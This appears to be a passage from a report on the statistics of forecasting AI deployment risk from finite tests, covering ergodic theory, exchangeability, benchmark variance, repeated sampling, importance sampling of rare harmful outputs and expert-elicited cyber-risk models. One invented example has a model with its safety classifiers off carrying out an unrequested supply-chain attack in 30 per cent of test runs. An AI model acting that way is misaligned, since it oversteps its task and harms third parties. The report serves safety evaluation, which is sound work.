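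In Pólya's urn, each draw changes the probabilities of later draws. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the chance of red on the next draw rises from a half to two thirds. Early luck therefore compounds, much as it does in Davies's account of positive feedback in economies. With probability 1, the share of red settles to a limit, but that limit is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

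The past frequency of red in a particular urn helps predict its later draws, but the ensemble average, which is 0.5 at every draw, does not. After 100 draws with 80 reds, the urn holds 81 red balls and 21 black ones, so the chance of red on the next draw is 81/102, or about 0.79. The long-run share of red has about a 95 per cent chance of lying between 0.71 and 0.87. One more ball now changes the proportions by less than a percentage point, so the feedback continues but has little effect. After only ten draws with eight reds, the 95 per cent range would have been about three times as wide.

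The urn's draws are stationary even though its contents change at every step. Someone who has not seen any draws would give red a probability of one half on both the first draw and the thousandth, and two reds in a row a probability of one third at any point in the sequence. The frequencies a forecaster observes can therefore settle even when the system keeps changing in response to its own history.

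The fixed sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, and so on, which always starts with 0, is not stationary, because the chance of a 1 is zero on odd dates and one on even dates. It is AMS, though, and the running frequency of 1s after n outcomes is never further from one half than 1/(2*n). After 101 outcomes, it is 0.495. The past frequency therefore predicts the future frequency almost perfectly, whereas the ensemble average at any one date is either 0 or 1 and does not indicate the long-run frequency. Similarly, testing an agent a thousand times at noon would miss its failures if it failed only in its overnight jobs.

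The last process consists of alternating blocks of zeros and ones, each twice as long as the last: one 0, two 1s, four 0s, eight 1s, and so on. The share of ones is 10/15 after 15 outcomes, 10/31 after 31, 42/63 after 63 and 42/127 after 127. It keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds forever, so the process is not AMS. After 255 outcomes, two thirds of the record is ones, but the next 256 outcomes are all zeros. The ensemble average at a given date is again either 0 or 1, and is just as useless for forecasting a frequency. Every outcome can be predicted from the rule, but not from the frequency alone.

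Suppose we toss a fair coin once at the start and, if it lands heads, swap all the zeros and ones in the doubling blocks. The ensemble average is then exactly one half at every date, but the running frequency still oscillates forever on both possible paths. A steady failure rate across many deployments therefore does not imply that the rate within any one of them will settle.

### Stationary processes as mixtures

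The mixed coins are more typical than they look. By the ergodic decomposition theorem, every stationary process is a mixture of stationary ergodic processes, known as its components. In symbols, the probability of an event *B* is

P(*B*) = ∫ μ(*B*) d*W*(μ),

where μ ranges over ergodic processes and *W* gives the weight of each. For the mixed coins, *W* puts a weight of one half on each coin. The process behaves as if somebody first drew an ergodic process at random and then let it run for ever. Nobody needs to have made such a draw. The urn behaves this way too, even though its long-run share of red depends on what happens after the start.

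Ryabko infers that anyone who observes a stationary process is in fact observing a stationary ergodic one. Györfi, Morvai and Yakowitz (1998), in *Limits to consistent on-line forecasting for ergodic time series*, likewise conclude that ergodicity "is not a vital assumption for prediction". This weakens O'Donnell's objection that nobody can find out whether a process is ergodic, because for someone following a single stationary path, the long-run forecast is the same whether or not it is.

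A growing record can also identify the component it comes from. *Decomposition of Stationary Processes into Ergodic Components* proves that, for processes with countably many components, there is a rule that settles on the right component with probability 1 when applied to longer and longer stretches of one path. The notes compare components to basins of attraction, which are sets of starting points that lead to the same long-run behaviour. Once an observer knows the component, more detail about the starting point does not improve the long-run forecast.

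However, the record of one path cannot reveal the weights. Suppose that in half of all hospitals the staff's habits make an agent fail once in 1,000 uses, and in the other half once in 100,000. After 10,000 uses, a hospital in the first group will have seen about ten failures and one in the second group most probably none, so each has a good idea which group it belongs to. But a developer about to sell the agent to another hospital needs to know the weights, which here are the shares of hospitals in each group. Ten more years of data from one hospital would not help the developer estimate them, but a few weeks of data from fifty hospitals would.

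### Exchangeability as a fact and as a judgement

The best-known case of the decomposition concerns sequences whose order carries no information. Bruno de Finetti called a sequence exchangeable if rearranging any finite number of its outcomes doesn't change their joint probability. In Pólya's urn, for example, drawing red, red, black has probability ½ × ⅔ × ¼, and drawing red, black, red has probability ½ × ⅓ × ½. Both equal 1/12.

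De Finetti proved that any infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of sequences of independent tosses, each with its own fixed bias θ:

P = ∫ P_θ d*W*(θ).

For the urn, *W* is uniform over biases between 0 and 1, so someone who sees only the colours cannot tell the urn from a coin with an unknown bias. The difference matters only to someone who can intervene. Removing the extra red ball after the first draw changes the odds of every later draw, but erasing a coin's first toss from the record does not change the coin's bias.

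Exchangeability is a stronger condition than stationarity. If a fair coin decides whether the alternating sequence starts with 0 or 1, the result is stationary but not exchangeable, because 0, 1, 0 has probability one half and its reordering 0, 0, 1 has probability zero. Under exchangeability, outcomes are independent within each component, so the error shrinks at a known rate.

De Finetti regarded exchangeability as a property of a person's beliefs, rather than of a process, as this report has treated it so far. *A Subjective Foundation of Objective Probability* (De Castro and Al-Najjar, 2009) describes it as a judgement that a series of experiments are similar. A tester who judges the agent's uses this way would accept the same odds on use 17 failing as on use 17 million failing. The tester claims only that nothing they know distinguishes the two uses, not that some objective probability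 governs both.

De Castro and Al-Najjar also prove a subjective counterpart of Birkhoff's theorem. They assume that a person's preferences among bets are transitive, monotone (the person never prefers a bet that pays less in every case) and continuous. The person need not have a probability for every event, or even be able to compare every pair of bets. If the preferences treat the order of the experiments as irrelevant in the required sense, the person must regard it as practically certain that frequencies settle, and must be indifferent between a bet on one toss and an asset that pays the long-run frequency of heads.

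Exchangeability replaces Davidson's factual premise with a psychological one. The forecaster only has to judge past and future uses to be similar, without establishing that the world is ergodic. Davidson's side objects to this replacement because, on his account, subjective probabilities do not remove true uncertainty. Applied to exchangeability, the objection is that when the future is open, a person has no good reason to think future uses will be similar to past ones, and believing so does not make them similar. If some possible outcomes are unknown, it is also unclear what the person should be comparing.

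The objection is sound but limited, and De Castro and Al-Najjar concede part of it. They note that uncountably many sequences of tosses have no limiting frequency. The sequence of doubling blocks is one. Someone who judges the outcomes exchangeable has therefore dismissed such sequences before seeing any data. De Castro and Al-Najjar also stress that exchangeability supplies the parameters, here the possible biases, and "little else", so it doesn't determine how much weight to give each bias.

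Believing that an agent's uses are exchangeable can also prevent someone from learning something obvious. If an agent works 900 times in a row and then fails 100 times in a row, most people would conclude that it had broken. But someone who believes the uses are exchangeable, and who initially considered all failure rates equally likely, must put the chance of failure on the next use at 101/1,002, or about 10 per cent, because the order of the outcomes is irrelevant to that belief.

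A sensible subjectivist would reply that nobody should be completely certain of exchangeability. The forecaster could give some weight to the possibility that the failure rate jumps at an unknown date, and a run of 100 failures would then make such a jump overwhelmingly likely. This works well for the kinds of change the forecaster has thought of, but Davidson's complaint about incomplete lists still applies to the rest. The subjective reading still makes the forecaster's assumptions visible, so others can criticize them one at a time.

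### How long is long enough?

None of the theorems so far bounds how many observations it takes for the frequency to get close to its limit. When outcomes are independent, Hoeffding's inequality gives such a bound. With 738 trials, the frequency will be within five percentage points of the true probability at least 95% of the time, whatever that probability is. No single number of trials is enough for every stationary ergodic process.

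The earlier coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8 show why. If the first coin is chosen at random and, after each toss, somebody swaps the coin in use for the other with a probability of one in a million, the process is stationary and ergodic, and the long-run share of heads is one half. Yet the first 1,000 tosses have a 99.9 per cent chance of involving only one coin, so the share of heads will almost certainly be near 0.2 or 0.8. Requiring a million tosses would not solve the problem, because the chance of a swap could be one in a billion.

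This shows that no fixed number of trials is enough for every ergodic process. In 1978, the German mathematician Ulrich Krengel proved the stronger result that for any schedule by which the error is supposed to shrink, however slow, there is a single ergodic process whose frequencies fall behind it infinitely often. Ryabko concludes that if stationarity and ergodicity are the only assumptions, every statistical method has only asymptotic guarantees, with no bound on its probability of error at any finite time.

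Takahashi (2011), in *Some limits to nonparametric estimation for ergodic processes*, notes that the ergodic theorem does not help us estimate a distribution to a prescribed accuracy unless we know the rate of convergence. He also proves that for any countable collection of estimation methods, there is an ergodic process of zeros and ones on which they all fail. The methods a computer could carry out form a countable collection, so better programming cannot remove the difficulty.

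Statisticians usually respond by assuming mixing conditions, which limit how strongly the distant past can influence the present. They can then often recover useful rates, but they have to justify the assumptions. Györfi and colleagues call mixing conditions plausible but difficult to check, and found virtually no literature on inferring them from data. Ryabko adds that nobody can verify them against a general alternative such as stationarity.

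The length of a record matters less than its length relative to the slowest important change in conditions. A year of data is plenty if conditions vary daily and weekly, but very little if they switch once a decade. The evaluator has to learn which case applies from knowledge of the system and its surroundings, because the record may contain no sign of the slow change.

### The limits of forecasting the next outcome

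Estimating how often a system fails is less ambitious than estimating the probability that its next use will fail, given everything that has happened so far. David Bailey showed in a 1976 dissertation that no single method can learn this probability for every stationary ergodic process, and Boris Ryabko (not Daniil, who wrote the 2019 book) sketched another proof in 1988. Györfi and colleagues noted that neither man had published a full proof, and wrote out a simplified version of Boris Ryabko's.

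A token moves on a ladder with rungs numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. It always climbs one rung from rungs 0 and 1. From rung 2 and above, a fair coin decides whether it climbs one rung or falls back to rung 0. The forecaster sees only a digit for each rung the token visits. Rungs 0 and 1 show 0, and all other even rungs show 1. An adversary who knows the forecasting method chooses in advance the digits for the odd rungs from 3 upwards.

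When the token first reaches rung 20, it either falls, making the next digit 0, or climbs, making the next digit whatever the adversary chose for rung 21. The token has never visited rung 21, so the record contains no information about that choice. If the forecaster puts the chance of a 1 at a quarter or more, the adversary will have set rung 21 to 0, so the true chance is zero. If the forecaster puts it below a quarter, the adversary will have set rung 21 to 1, so the true chance is one half. Either way, the forecast is wrong by at least a quarter. Since the forecast may depend on the token's route, the adversary can only set the digit against whichever kind of forecast is more probable. That still ensures, with a probability of at least one eighth, that errors of a quarter or more recur forever.

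These errors become rarer as time goes on. In the long run, the token is on rung 20 about once in a million steps and on rung 40 about once in a trillion. Györfi and colleagues point out that other methods, although "terribly unwieldy", do achieve convergence in probability, which means that the chance of an error larger than any given size tends to zero. The average error can therefore vanish even though large errors never stop. (Some methods obtain average guarantees of a different kind without assuming any probabilities at all.)

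The ladder is artificial, but it illustrates a real difficulty. The forecaster goes wrong when the system reaches a state for the first time. For a deployed agent, this might be its longest session so far or its first payment above a million dollars. Rare forecasting errors hardly matter to deployment risk if harm is spread evenly over ordinary uses, but if harm is concentrated in unprecedented situations, a method whose average error shrinks to zero may still be wrong in the cases that cause the most harm.

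### What a test for ergodicity has to assume

The most useful check on evaluators' assumptions would be to compare the test record with the first months of deployment and ask whether one process could have produced both. Daniil Ryabko proves that no method can answer this question for stationary ergodic processes in general, even with samples that grow without limit. Because frequencies can settle arbitrarily slowly, one can construct, for any proposed method, a process on which its answer keeps changing forever. The same difficulty makes it impossible to decide whether a single record contains a change of distribution.

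Some closely related questions can be answered. Given long enough records from three sources, a method can tell whether the third source is more like the first or the second. An evaluator could therefore ask whether a new deployment is more like the benchmark or the previous model's deployment, although no theorem gives the amount of data needed for a correct answer. A method can also estimate where a record's distribution changes, if we already know that it changes exactly once.

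An evaluator may also want to know whether two customers' failures are independent. Yao (2026) proves in *Independence Is Not Always Consistently Testable* that no test can reliably decide this, even when the two failure records are jointly stationary and ergodic. For any test that eventually detects every kind of dependence, there is some pair of independent processes for which the false-alarm rate repeatedly returns to about one half or more as the records grow longer.

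Yao's proof uses sequences that alternate between 0 and 1 but slip once in every long cycle. Suppose one sequence has a cycle of 10,007 steps, the other has a cycle of 10,009, and each starts at a random point. The two sequences are independent, but over a window of 100 steps they will usually look dependent, because they either match at every step or differ at every step. With longer cycles, this pattern usually lasts over longer windows.

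*A Consistent Test of Stationary-Ergodicity* (Domowitz and El-Gamal, 1993) presents a test of ergodicity for known Markov processes, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state. The user must know the rule that generates the process. The test applies to an estimated rule only if the user ignores the error in the estimate. These conditions are reasonable for checking an economic model or an algorithm, but the evaluator of a deployed system has no such rule.

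Domowitz and El-Gamal's later paper, *A Consistent Nonparametric Test of Ergodicity for Time Series with Applications*, presents a test that does not require a specific parametric model. They report that the test has asymptotically maximal power against processes that are stationary but not ergodic, and that it does not reject a nonstationary process that is still ergodic.

The ergodic decomposition limits what a test of ergodicity can achieve from a single path. Suppose a test wrongly rejects ergodicity at most 5 per cent of the time for every stationary ergodic process. A stationary nonergodic process is a mixture of such processes, so the test detects its nonergodicity at most 5 per cent of the time too. Detecting it more often, with the same limit on false alarms, requires restricting the processes under consideration or observing more than one path.

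Stationarity tests have a similar limitation. *Stationarity as a Path Property with Applications in Time Series Analysis* (2015) describes a set of paths that no stationarity test of a certain general kind can distinguish from a typical path of a stationary process. Passing such a test is therefore weak evidence about the process that produced a record.

A developer can make up for the shortage of paths by simulating many deployments from different starting points. If the simulated failure rates settle on different values, the simulated process is nonergodic, or at least settles too slowly to be treated as ergodic over the length of the runs. This result applies to the real deployment only to the extent that the simulated customers and fraudsters behave like real ones.

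### Davidson's third statement revised

Davidson's third statement is too strong for stationary processes. Even if such a process is nonergodic, its past frequencies still reveal its future ones along the same path, although the ensemble average is misleading. Examples are the mixed coins, the urn and a deployment whose failure rate depends on its first customers.

The statement is also too strong for AMS processes that are not stationary, but these need more care. Suppose an agent fails once in 10,000 uses for its first 100 million uses, and once in 1,000 from then on. The running frequency will eventually approach one in 1,000, but after another 100 million uses it is still only 0.00055, a little over half the current rate. An evaluator who counts only recent failures will get much closer, though with more random error because the sample is smaller. A stable frequency may also offer little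 reassurance, since a system that has shut down permanently after a disaster has a constant failure rate of zero.

Davidson is right if probabilities keep drifting and their average over time never settles. The doubling blocks show how badly even a long, carefully kept record can then mislead. Some deployments may be like this, if developers, users and fraudsters keep responding to one another in ways that never average out. But a critic who uses this argument against a particular forecast has to give reasons to expect such drift within the forecast period. Showing that the process is nonergodic is not enough, because the urn is also nonergodic and its past frequencies still reveal future ones.

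These results all connect a path's future to its own past. In the running example, the agent's first months of real use can therefore inform a forecast for the later months. The 3,000 clean tests are not part of that deployment, so even if the deployment is stationary, Birkhoff's theorem gives no reason to expect the deployment's failure rate to match the rate in the tests.

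## Estimating deployment risk from a fixed set of tests

A developer has to decide whether to release an agent before seeing how it performs in real use. The tests are the only record, so any estimate of deployment risk needs a premise that links their results to future use. Davidson called this premise the ergodic axiom. People who evaluate AI systems rarely use the term, but each of their methods relies on an assumption that serves the same purpose.

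Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79 per cent rely mainly or entirely on the share of trials with a given outcome, such as a harmful answer. They object that some benchmark authors present this share as a probability, although most report no confidence interval and do not consider how the share might change under other conditions. Deployment risk depends on the severity of harm as well as its probability, but only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish between levels of harm.

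### What a clean record rules out

Suppose the agent has the same chance *p* of a serious failure on every trial, and the trials are independent. Its chance of passing all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 3,000 clean trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is about one in 1,000 uses. At a million uses a day, there could be up to about 1,000 serious failures a day. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million clean trials, and an agent at that limit would still fail about once a day. Lowering it to one failure a year would take about 1.1 billion clean trials. A single failure among the original 3,000 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6 in 1,000.

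The limit means that an agent with a higher failure rate would pass all the tests less than one time in twenty. People often misread it as a 95 per cent chance that the true rate lies below the limit. The difference matters when a developer tests many versions. If twenty versions each fail once in 1,000 uses, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one of them passes all 3,000 tests, so a developer who releases the first version to pass may be releasing one that passed by chance.

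To give a probability for the failure rate itself, the tester needs a prior, a set of weights on the possible rates before any testing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered software that must almost never fail, such as the flight controls of an airliner. Suppose a system has run for a time *t* without failure, and the observer began with a flat prior, which treats all failure rates as equally plausible. The chance that it will run for a further time *s* without failure is then

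*t*/(*t* + *s*).

When *s* equals *t*, this is one half, so a clean record of any length gives only an even chance of another of the same length. For the agent, 3,000 clean tests give an even chance that the next 3,000 uses will be clean. At a million uses a day, 3,000 uses take a little over four minutes. The chance of a clean first day is 0.3 per cent, and that of a clean year is about one in 120,000.

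The developer might object that a flat prior ignores the care that went into the agent. Suppose the developer instead starts out thinking it equally likely that the agent cannot fail seriously and that it has some unknown failure rate, with all rates equally plausible. After the same 3,000 clean tests, the chance of a clean year is then 99.97 per cent, compared with one in 120,000 under the flat prior. The whole difference comes from the prior, since the evidence is the same. The optimistic prior is hard to defend for a language model, which picks its words partly at random and often gives even very bad answers a small probability, but 3,000 tests cannot settle which prior is reasonable.

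Whatever the prior, the forecaster has to judge the coming uses exchangeable with the tests, in de Finetti's sense. The binomial limit likewise needs *p* to be the same in deployment as in testing. Both calculations deal with the sampling error and set the errors of representativeness and persistence to zero. (Other bounds leave room for a stated amount of distribution shift.)

### Fixed items and similar items

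The binomial limit assumes the 3,000 trials are independent. But testers often run the same task several times, and the number of trials then overstates how much they know about other tasks. If an agent always fails or always succeeds on a given task, running 300 tasks ten times each gives no more information than running each once. The upper limit on the failure rate is then one in 100, which would allow 10,000 failures a day.

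*New Report* (2026), by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), introduces a longer publication, AI 800-3, and distinguishes two things that a single score can represent. Benchmark accuracy is a system's performance on the questions in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is its performance across the wider population of similar questions.

Some algebra shows how far apart they can be. Let *pᵢ* be the chance of failure on item *i*, and suppose the tester runs each of *k* items *m* times. Let *W* be the average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*), which measures how erratic the system is on any given item, and let *B* be the variance of *pᵢ* between items. The squared standard error of the observed failure rate is

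*W*/(*km*) for the benchmark's own items, and

*B*/*k* + *W*/(*km*) for the population of similar items.

Running each item more often shrinks *W*/(*km*) but does not change *B*/*k*. Suppose the agent fails 2 per cent of trials on 300 items with ten runs each. If it fails six items every time and never fails the other 294, its failure rate on the benchmark is exactly 2 per cent, with no sampling error, but its rate across similar items could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 3.6 per cent. If it instead has a 2 per cent chance of failing each item on each run, the range is about 1.5 to 2.5 per cent for both rates.

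NIST points out that, as a result, two models can differ significantly on a benchmark's own questions without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. A buyer who reads a leaderboard as a ranking of general safety may be relying on differences that would disappear with another set of similar questions.

NIST also demonstrates a more elaborate technique, the generalized linear mixed model, which estimates each question's difficulty and each system's ability. It gives narrower intervals but requires more assumptions about the data. It can also reveal patterns that an average hides. For example, a group of models scored about 83 per cent both on word problems about small tables and on checking logical arguments. The models answered each table problem more consistently than each logical argument, but their success varied more from one table problem to another.

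Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) contrasts an agent that always fails on the same tasks with one that fails on different tasks in each run. Developers can repair or block a fixed set of failing tasks, but not a set that changes from run to run. Accuracy scores do not distinguish between the two agents. The comment draws on a study of 14 models, with five runs per task, in which accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025 while overall reliability improved only marginally.

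Generalized accuracy applies only to the evaluation distribution, so it is not a forecast of deployment. It treats the benchmark's items as a random sample from a population of similar items, but in practice people write or select the items, and nobody has a list of the population. It also has no date. The comment from Princeton University quotes a definition of reliability that NIST adopted from an international standard, the ability to perform without failure "for a given time interval, under given conditions". Neither kind of accuracy includes a time interval, so a forecaster has to add one.

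### Multiplying by the number of uses

The simplest way to add a time interval is to multiply. If *Q* is the number of uses in the period and *p̂* is the measured failure rate, then

expected failures = *Q* × *p̂*.

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, uses this formula to argue for running each prompt many times. He took 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH, a safety benchmark, and first ran each one three times per model. Two small models had similar safety scores, 0.978 for Google's Gemma 3N E4B and 0.989 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. When he ran every prompt 100 times, Gemma failed 19.5 per cent of the time and GPT-OSS 7.8 per cent. For 100,000 queries, the formula gives 19,504 expected failures for Gemma and 7,821 for GPT-OSS.

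Broadwater concludes that a few runs per prompt can hide large differences between models. More runs make an average more precise but should not move it systematically in one direction. On the scoring scale he describes, Gemma's answers in the long runs would average about 0.88, which is so far below 0.978 that chance is an unlikely explanation. The two evaluations probably differed in scoring as well as in the number of runs.

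His results also depend heavily on what counts as a failure. If only harmful answers count, the expected numbers per 100,000 queries fall to 5,361 for Gemma and 1,262 for GPT-OSS. Adding answers that do not clearly refuse a harmful request raises Gemma's figure to 19,504 but GPT-OSS's only to 1,715. Incoherent answers account for the rest of GPT-OSS's 7,821. The same set of answers can therefore make Gemma look from 2.5 to 11 times as risky as GPT-OSS, depending on the definition.

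Broadwater states that the formula assumes independent queries under fixed operating conditions. He calls it a first-order approximation, which leaves out drift, user adaptation and correlated failures.

Estimating the average number of failures doesn't require them to be independent, because expected values add up even when events are dependent. Dependence does affect how much the daily count varies. If failures are independent and average ten a day, most days will have between 4 and 17. A faulty update that strikes about once in a hundred days and causes 1,000 failures would produce the same average, with no failures on the days in between. A hospital or a bank would need to prepare very differently for these two patterns.

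The assumption of fixed conditions matters much more. The multiplication works only if *p̂* is the average failure rate over the uses that actually occur. Broadwater's 90 prompts all concern risks such as fraud, weapons and breaches of privacy, so his forecast of 19,504 failures applies only to a service whose users ask about nothing else. The conditions also include the software settings. When he raised the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, from 0 to 0.8, the failure rate of GPT-OSS fell from about 8 per cent to about 3 per cent, while Gemma's barely changed.

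Yu and colleagues propose a correction for the mix of requests. For each category of harmful request, they calculate

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence,

where prevalence is the share of real queries that fall into the category. Their example is Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. They take its refusal rates from a benchmark and the prevalences from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Haiku refused 95.1 per cent of hateful or toxic requests and 84.8 per cent of sexual ones, so on the benchmark it was about three times as likely to go along with a sexual request. But hateful requests make up only 0.14 per cent of the real queries and sexual requests 5.93 per cent. At a million queries a day, the formula gives about 69 unrefused hateful requests and about 9,000 unrefused sexual ones, a ratio of 130 to one. (Yu and colleagues print a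 lower figure for sexual content, equivalent to about 1,200 a day, but it does not follow from their formula and inputs.)

Unlike the earlier calculations, the correction reduces the error of representativeness. It still assumes that the benchmark's prompts are as hard to refuse as real users' prompts in the same category. A developer who has traffic from an earlier model can avoid that assumption by testing on that traffic, as Williams and colleagues did. Both methods assume that the mix of requests will stay the same as when it was recorded.

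### A rate measured with the safeguards off

The multiplication can give a badly wrong estimate when the test conditions differ from those of deployment. In an invented example, testers give a model a hacking task in a simulated network and switch off its classifiers, the programs that normally screen its work for dangerous activity. In 30 per cent of runs, the model carries out a supply-chain attack that nobody asked for, reaching its victims through software or suppliers they already trust. An earlier model does the same in 6 per cent of runs.

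Multiplying 30 per cent by a million uses a day would give 300,000 supply-chain attacks a day. That figure is absurd, because most people use a model for tasks that offer no occasion for such an attack, and in deployment the classifiers should stop some of the attempts that remain. A deployment rate would need at least two further factors:

attacks per use = (share of uses that resemble the test) × 0.3 × (share of attempts that get past the safeguards).

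Suppose one use in 100,000 resembles the test and the safeguards miss one attempt in 100. At the attempt rate measured in the test, a million uses a day would then lead to about 11 attacks a year. If both assumed rates were ten times higher, there would be about 1,100. The test measures only the attempt rate, and even that might differ outside a simulation.

Such a result would still be valuable because a test without safeguards shows what might happen if they failed or somebody removed them, which a test with safeguards could hide. Comparing the two models is also more reliable than interpreting either rate alone. If both faced the same conditions, the newer model was five times as likely as its predecessor to carry out the attack, and a developer could act on that without knowing how often those conditions arise in real use.

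### Failures too rare to sample directly

The measured rate of the worst failures is usually zero, so it cannot be scaled up to estimate deployment risk. That zero can also be misleading, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They put 313 harmful requests to five language models trained to refuse such requests. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests when it answered each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent when it answered each one 10,000 times. For Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious of the five, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

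Generating 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating the probability of rare events. They make an altered, unsafe version of the model that gives harmful answers much more often, and draw the sample from that version. They then correct for the alteration by giving each answer a weight. If *h*(*xᵢ*) is 1 when answer *xᵢ* is harmful and 0 otherwise, the estimated risk from *k* answers is

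(1/*k*) × the sum of *h*(*xᵢ*) × *p*(*xᵢ*)/*u*(*xᵢ*),

where *p*(*xᵢ*) is the probability of the answer under the original model and *u*(*xᵢ*) its probability under the unsafe version.

Suppose the original model gives one particular harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, and the unsafe version gives it half the time. Each appearance has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 500 answers from the unsafe version, it appears about 250 times. The estimate is therefore 250 × 0.0002/500, or 0.0001, the correct rate. Five hundred answers from the original model would have a 95 per cent chance of not including it. In the experiments, the method matched the results of direct sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many answers.

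Angell and colleagues' version of the technique requires access to the model's internal workings, so an outsider cannot apply it to a closed commercial system. It also relies on another language model to identify harmful answers. And if the unsafe version very rarely produces a kind of harm that the original can produce, a sample of ordinary size will probably miss it.

The main difficulty for deployment is that the estimate applies to one exact wording. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models under test. The rewordings often shifted the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For a request about how to make somebody feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would answer harmfully was five in a trillion with the original wording and 1.5 in 1,000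 with the riskiest rewording. Nobody could confirm a probability as small as the first by direct sampling, so the exact ratio between the two estimates means little. But when the researchers sampled directly from the rewordings with the highest estimates, harmful answers did appear sooner.

A tester can know the risk of one query quite precisely and still know little about the query a user will type tomorrow. Importance sampling lets the tester reduce the sampling error for a given wording with far fewer trials, but it does not show which wordings users will choose.

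### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

When risk varies this much between queries, most of the danger may come from a few that are not in the test set. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to forecast the risk of those unseen queries from the riskiest ones in the test set. They first estimate each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with the behaviour in question. A query that has never produced a harmful answer can still have an elicitation probability of one in a million, which a count of zero failures would not show.

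Let *R*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches or exceeds, which roughly indicates how risky the worst of *n* queries will be. Jones and colleagues find that, for large *n*, it approximately follows a power law,

−log *R*(*n*) = *C* × *n*⁻ᶜ,

with two constants, *C* and *c*, that they estimate from the ten riskiest test queries. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with the largest values in a sample, gives some reason to expect this pattern. The forecaster fits the curve to the test queries and extends it to a larger *n*.

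Suppose that, in a test set of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4, and the power law implies that it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries. It is about −2.7 for 10,000 queries and −1.8 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries is therefore forecast to produce the harmful behaviour about once in 60 attempts, compared with once in 10,000 for the worst query in the test set.

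Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using up to 1,000 queries to make the forecasts and up to 90,000 to check them. The forecasts for the riskiest query came within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. Most of the probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute error was below two percentage points. The method underestimated the risk in 34 per cent of cases, while a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the test queries did so in 72 per cent. This is an advantage for a safety forecast, since an underestimate may lead a developer to release a system that should have been held back.

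In the same experiments, forecasts of the chance that at least one of many queries would produce the harmful output were off by a factor of about 20 on average. Such forecasts would be too imprecise for a developer who wants to know whether to expect one incident or twenty, but they might be good enough to distinguish an almost certain incident from an almost impossible one.

The method depends on two premises. The first is that the curve keeps its shape beyond the data. If one user in a million does something unlike any of the test queries, such as uploading a corrupted medical record, the ten riskiest test queries may be no help in predicting how the model will react. The second, which Jones and colleagues state outright, is that evaluation queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They hope that past queries will represent future ones for many kinds of risk, but they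 acknowledge that attackers may adapt and that people may put models to new uses. The second premise held in their experiments because they drew both sets from the same pool of generated queries.

The same applies to a test by Angell and colleagues. They split 7,725 rewordings at random, used 30 per cent to forecast the worst risk among the remaining 70 per cent, and found good agreement. But the rewordings came from only 309 original requests. If the researchers split them one by one, as their description suggests, nearly every request had rewordings in both parts. It is considerably easier to predict the risk of a new wording of a familiar request than that of a request nobody has thought of.

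The size of the extrapolation also matters. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for deployments up to about 1,000 times the size of the test set. In the running example, the first day's million uses are within that range, at about 330 times the 3,000 tests. The year's 365 million uses are more than 120,000 times the number of tests, so a forecast for the year would be untested even if the agent's users never changed their habits.

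### Risk models built on expert judgement

All these methods count or predict the behaviour of a model. The harm that people care about often depends on what others do with that behaviour. An AI system that can write malicious software causes no damage until a criminal uses it, gets into a company's network and steals something. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, divide one such scenario into steps. A criminal group sends deceptive emails to employees of a large American company, installs malicious software, moves through the network, and steals data or money or demands a ransom. The expected damage in a year is

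groups × attempts per group × *P*(access) × *P*(malware) × *P*(success) × damage per attack,

where each probability is conditional on the steps before it.

In a pilot study at SaferAI, a research organisation, the researchers estimated only the probability that the group succeeds in developing and installing the malware. They used Cybench, a set of hacking exercises whose difficulty can be measured by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. They chose five exercises with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each, they asked cybersecurity experts how likely the group would be to succeed if that exercise were the hardest its AI system could solve. The experts each wrote down an estimate, discussed one another's estimates, and then revised their own.

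The researchers told the experts that the chance without AI was 25 per cent, a figure professional forecasters had produced for another study. The experts estimated 30 to 35 per cent with the AI models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and 40 to 65 per cent with a model that could solve all of Cybench.

Suppose, using invented numbers for everything except the malware step, that 20 groups each make ten attempts a year, 30 per cent of attempts gain access, 40 per cent of those with working malware achieve their aim, and each successful attack costs $5 million. A 25 per cent chance of success at the malware step results in six successful attacks and $30 million of damage a year. A chance of 40 to 65 per cent results in about 10 to 16 successful attacks and $48 million to $78 million of damage. The calculation converts a benchmark result into a sum of money, which a regulator or an insurer can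 compare with other risks.

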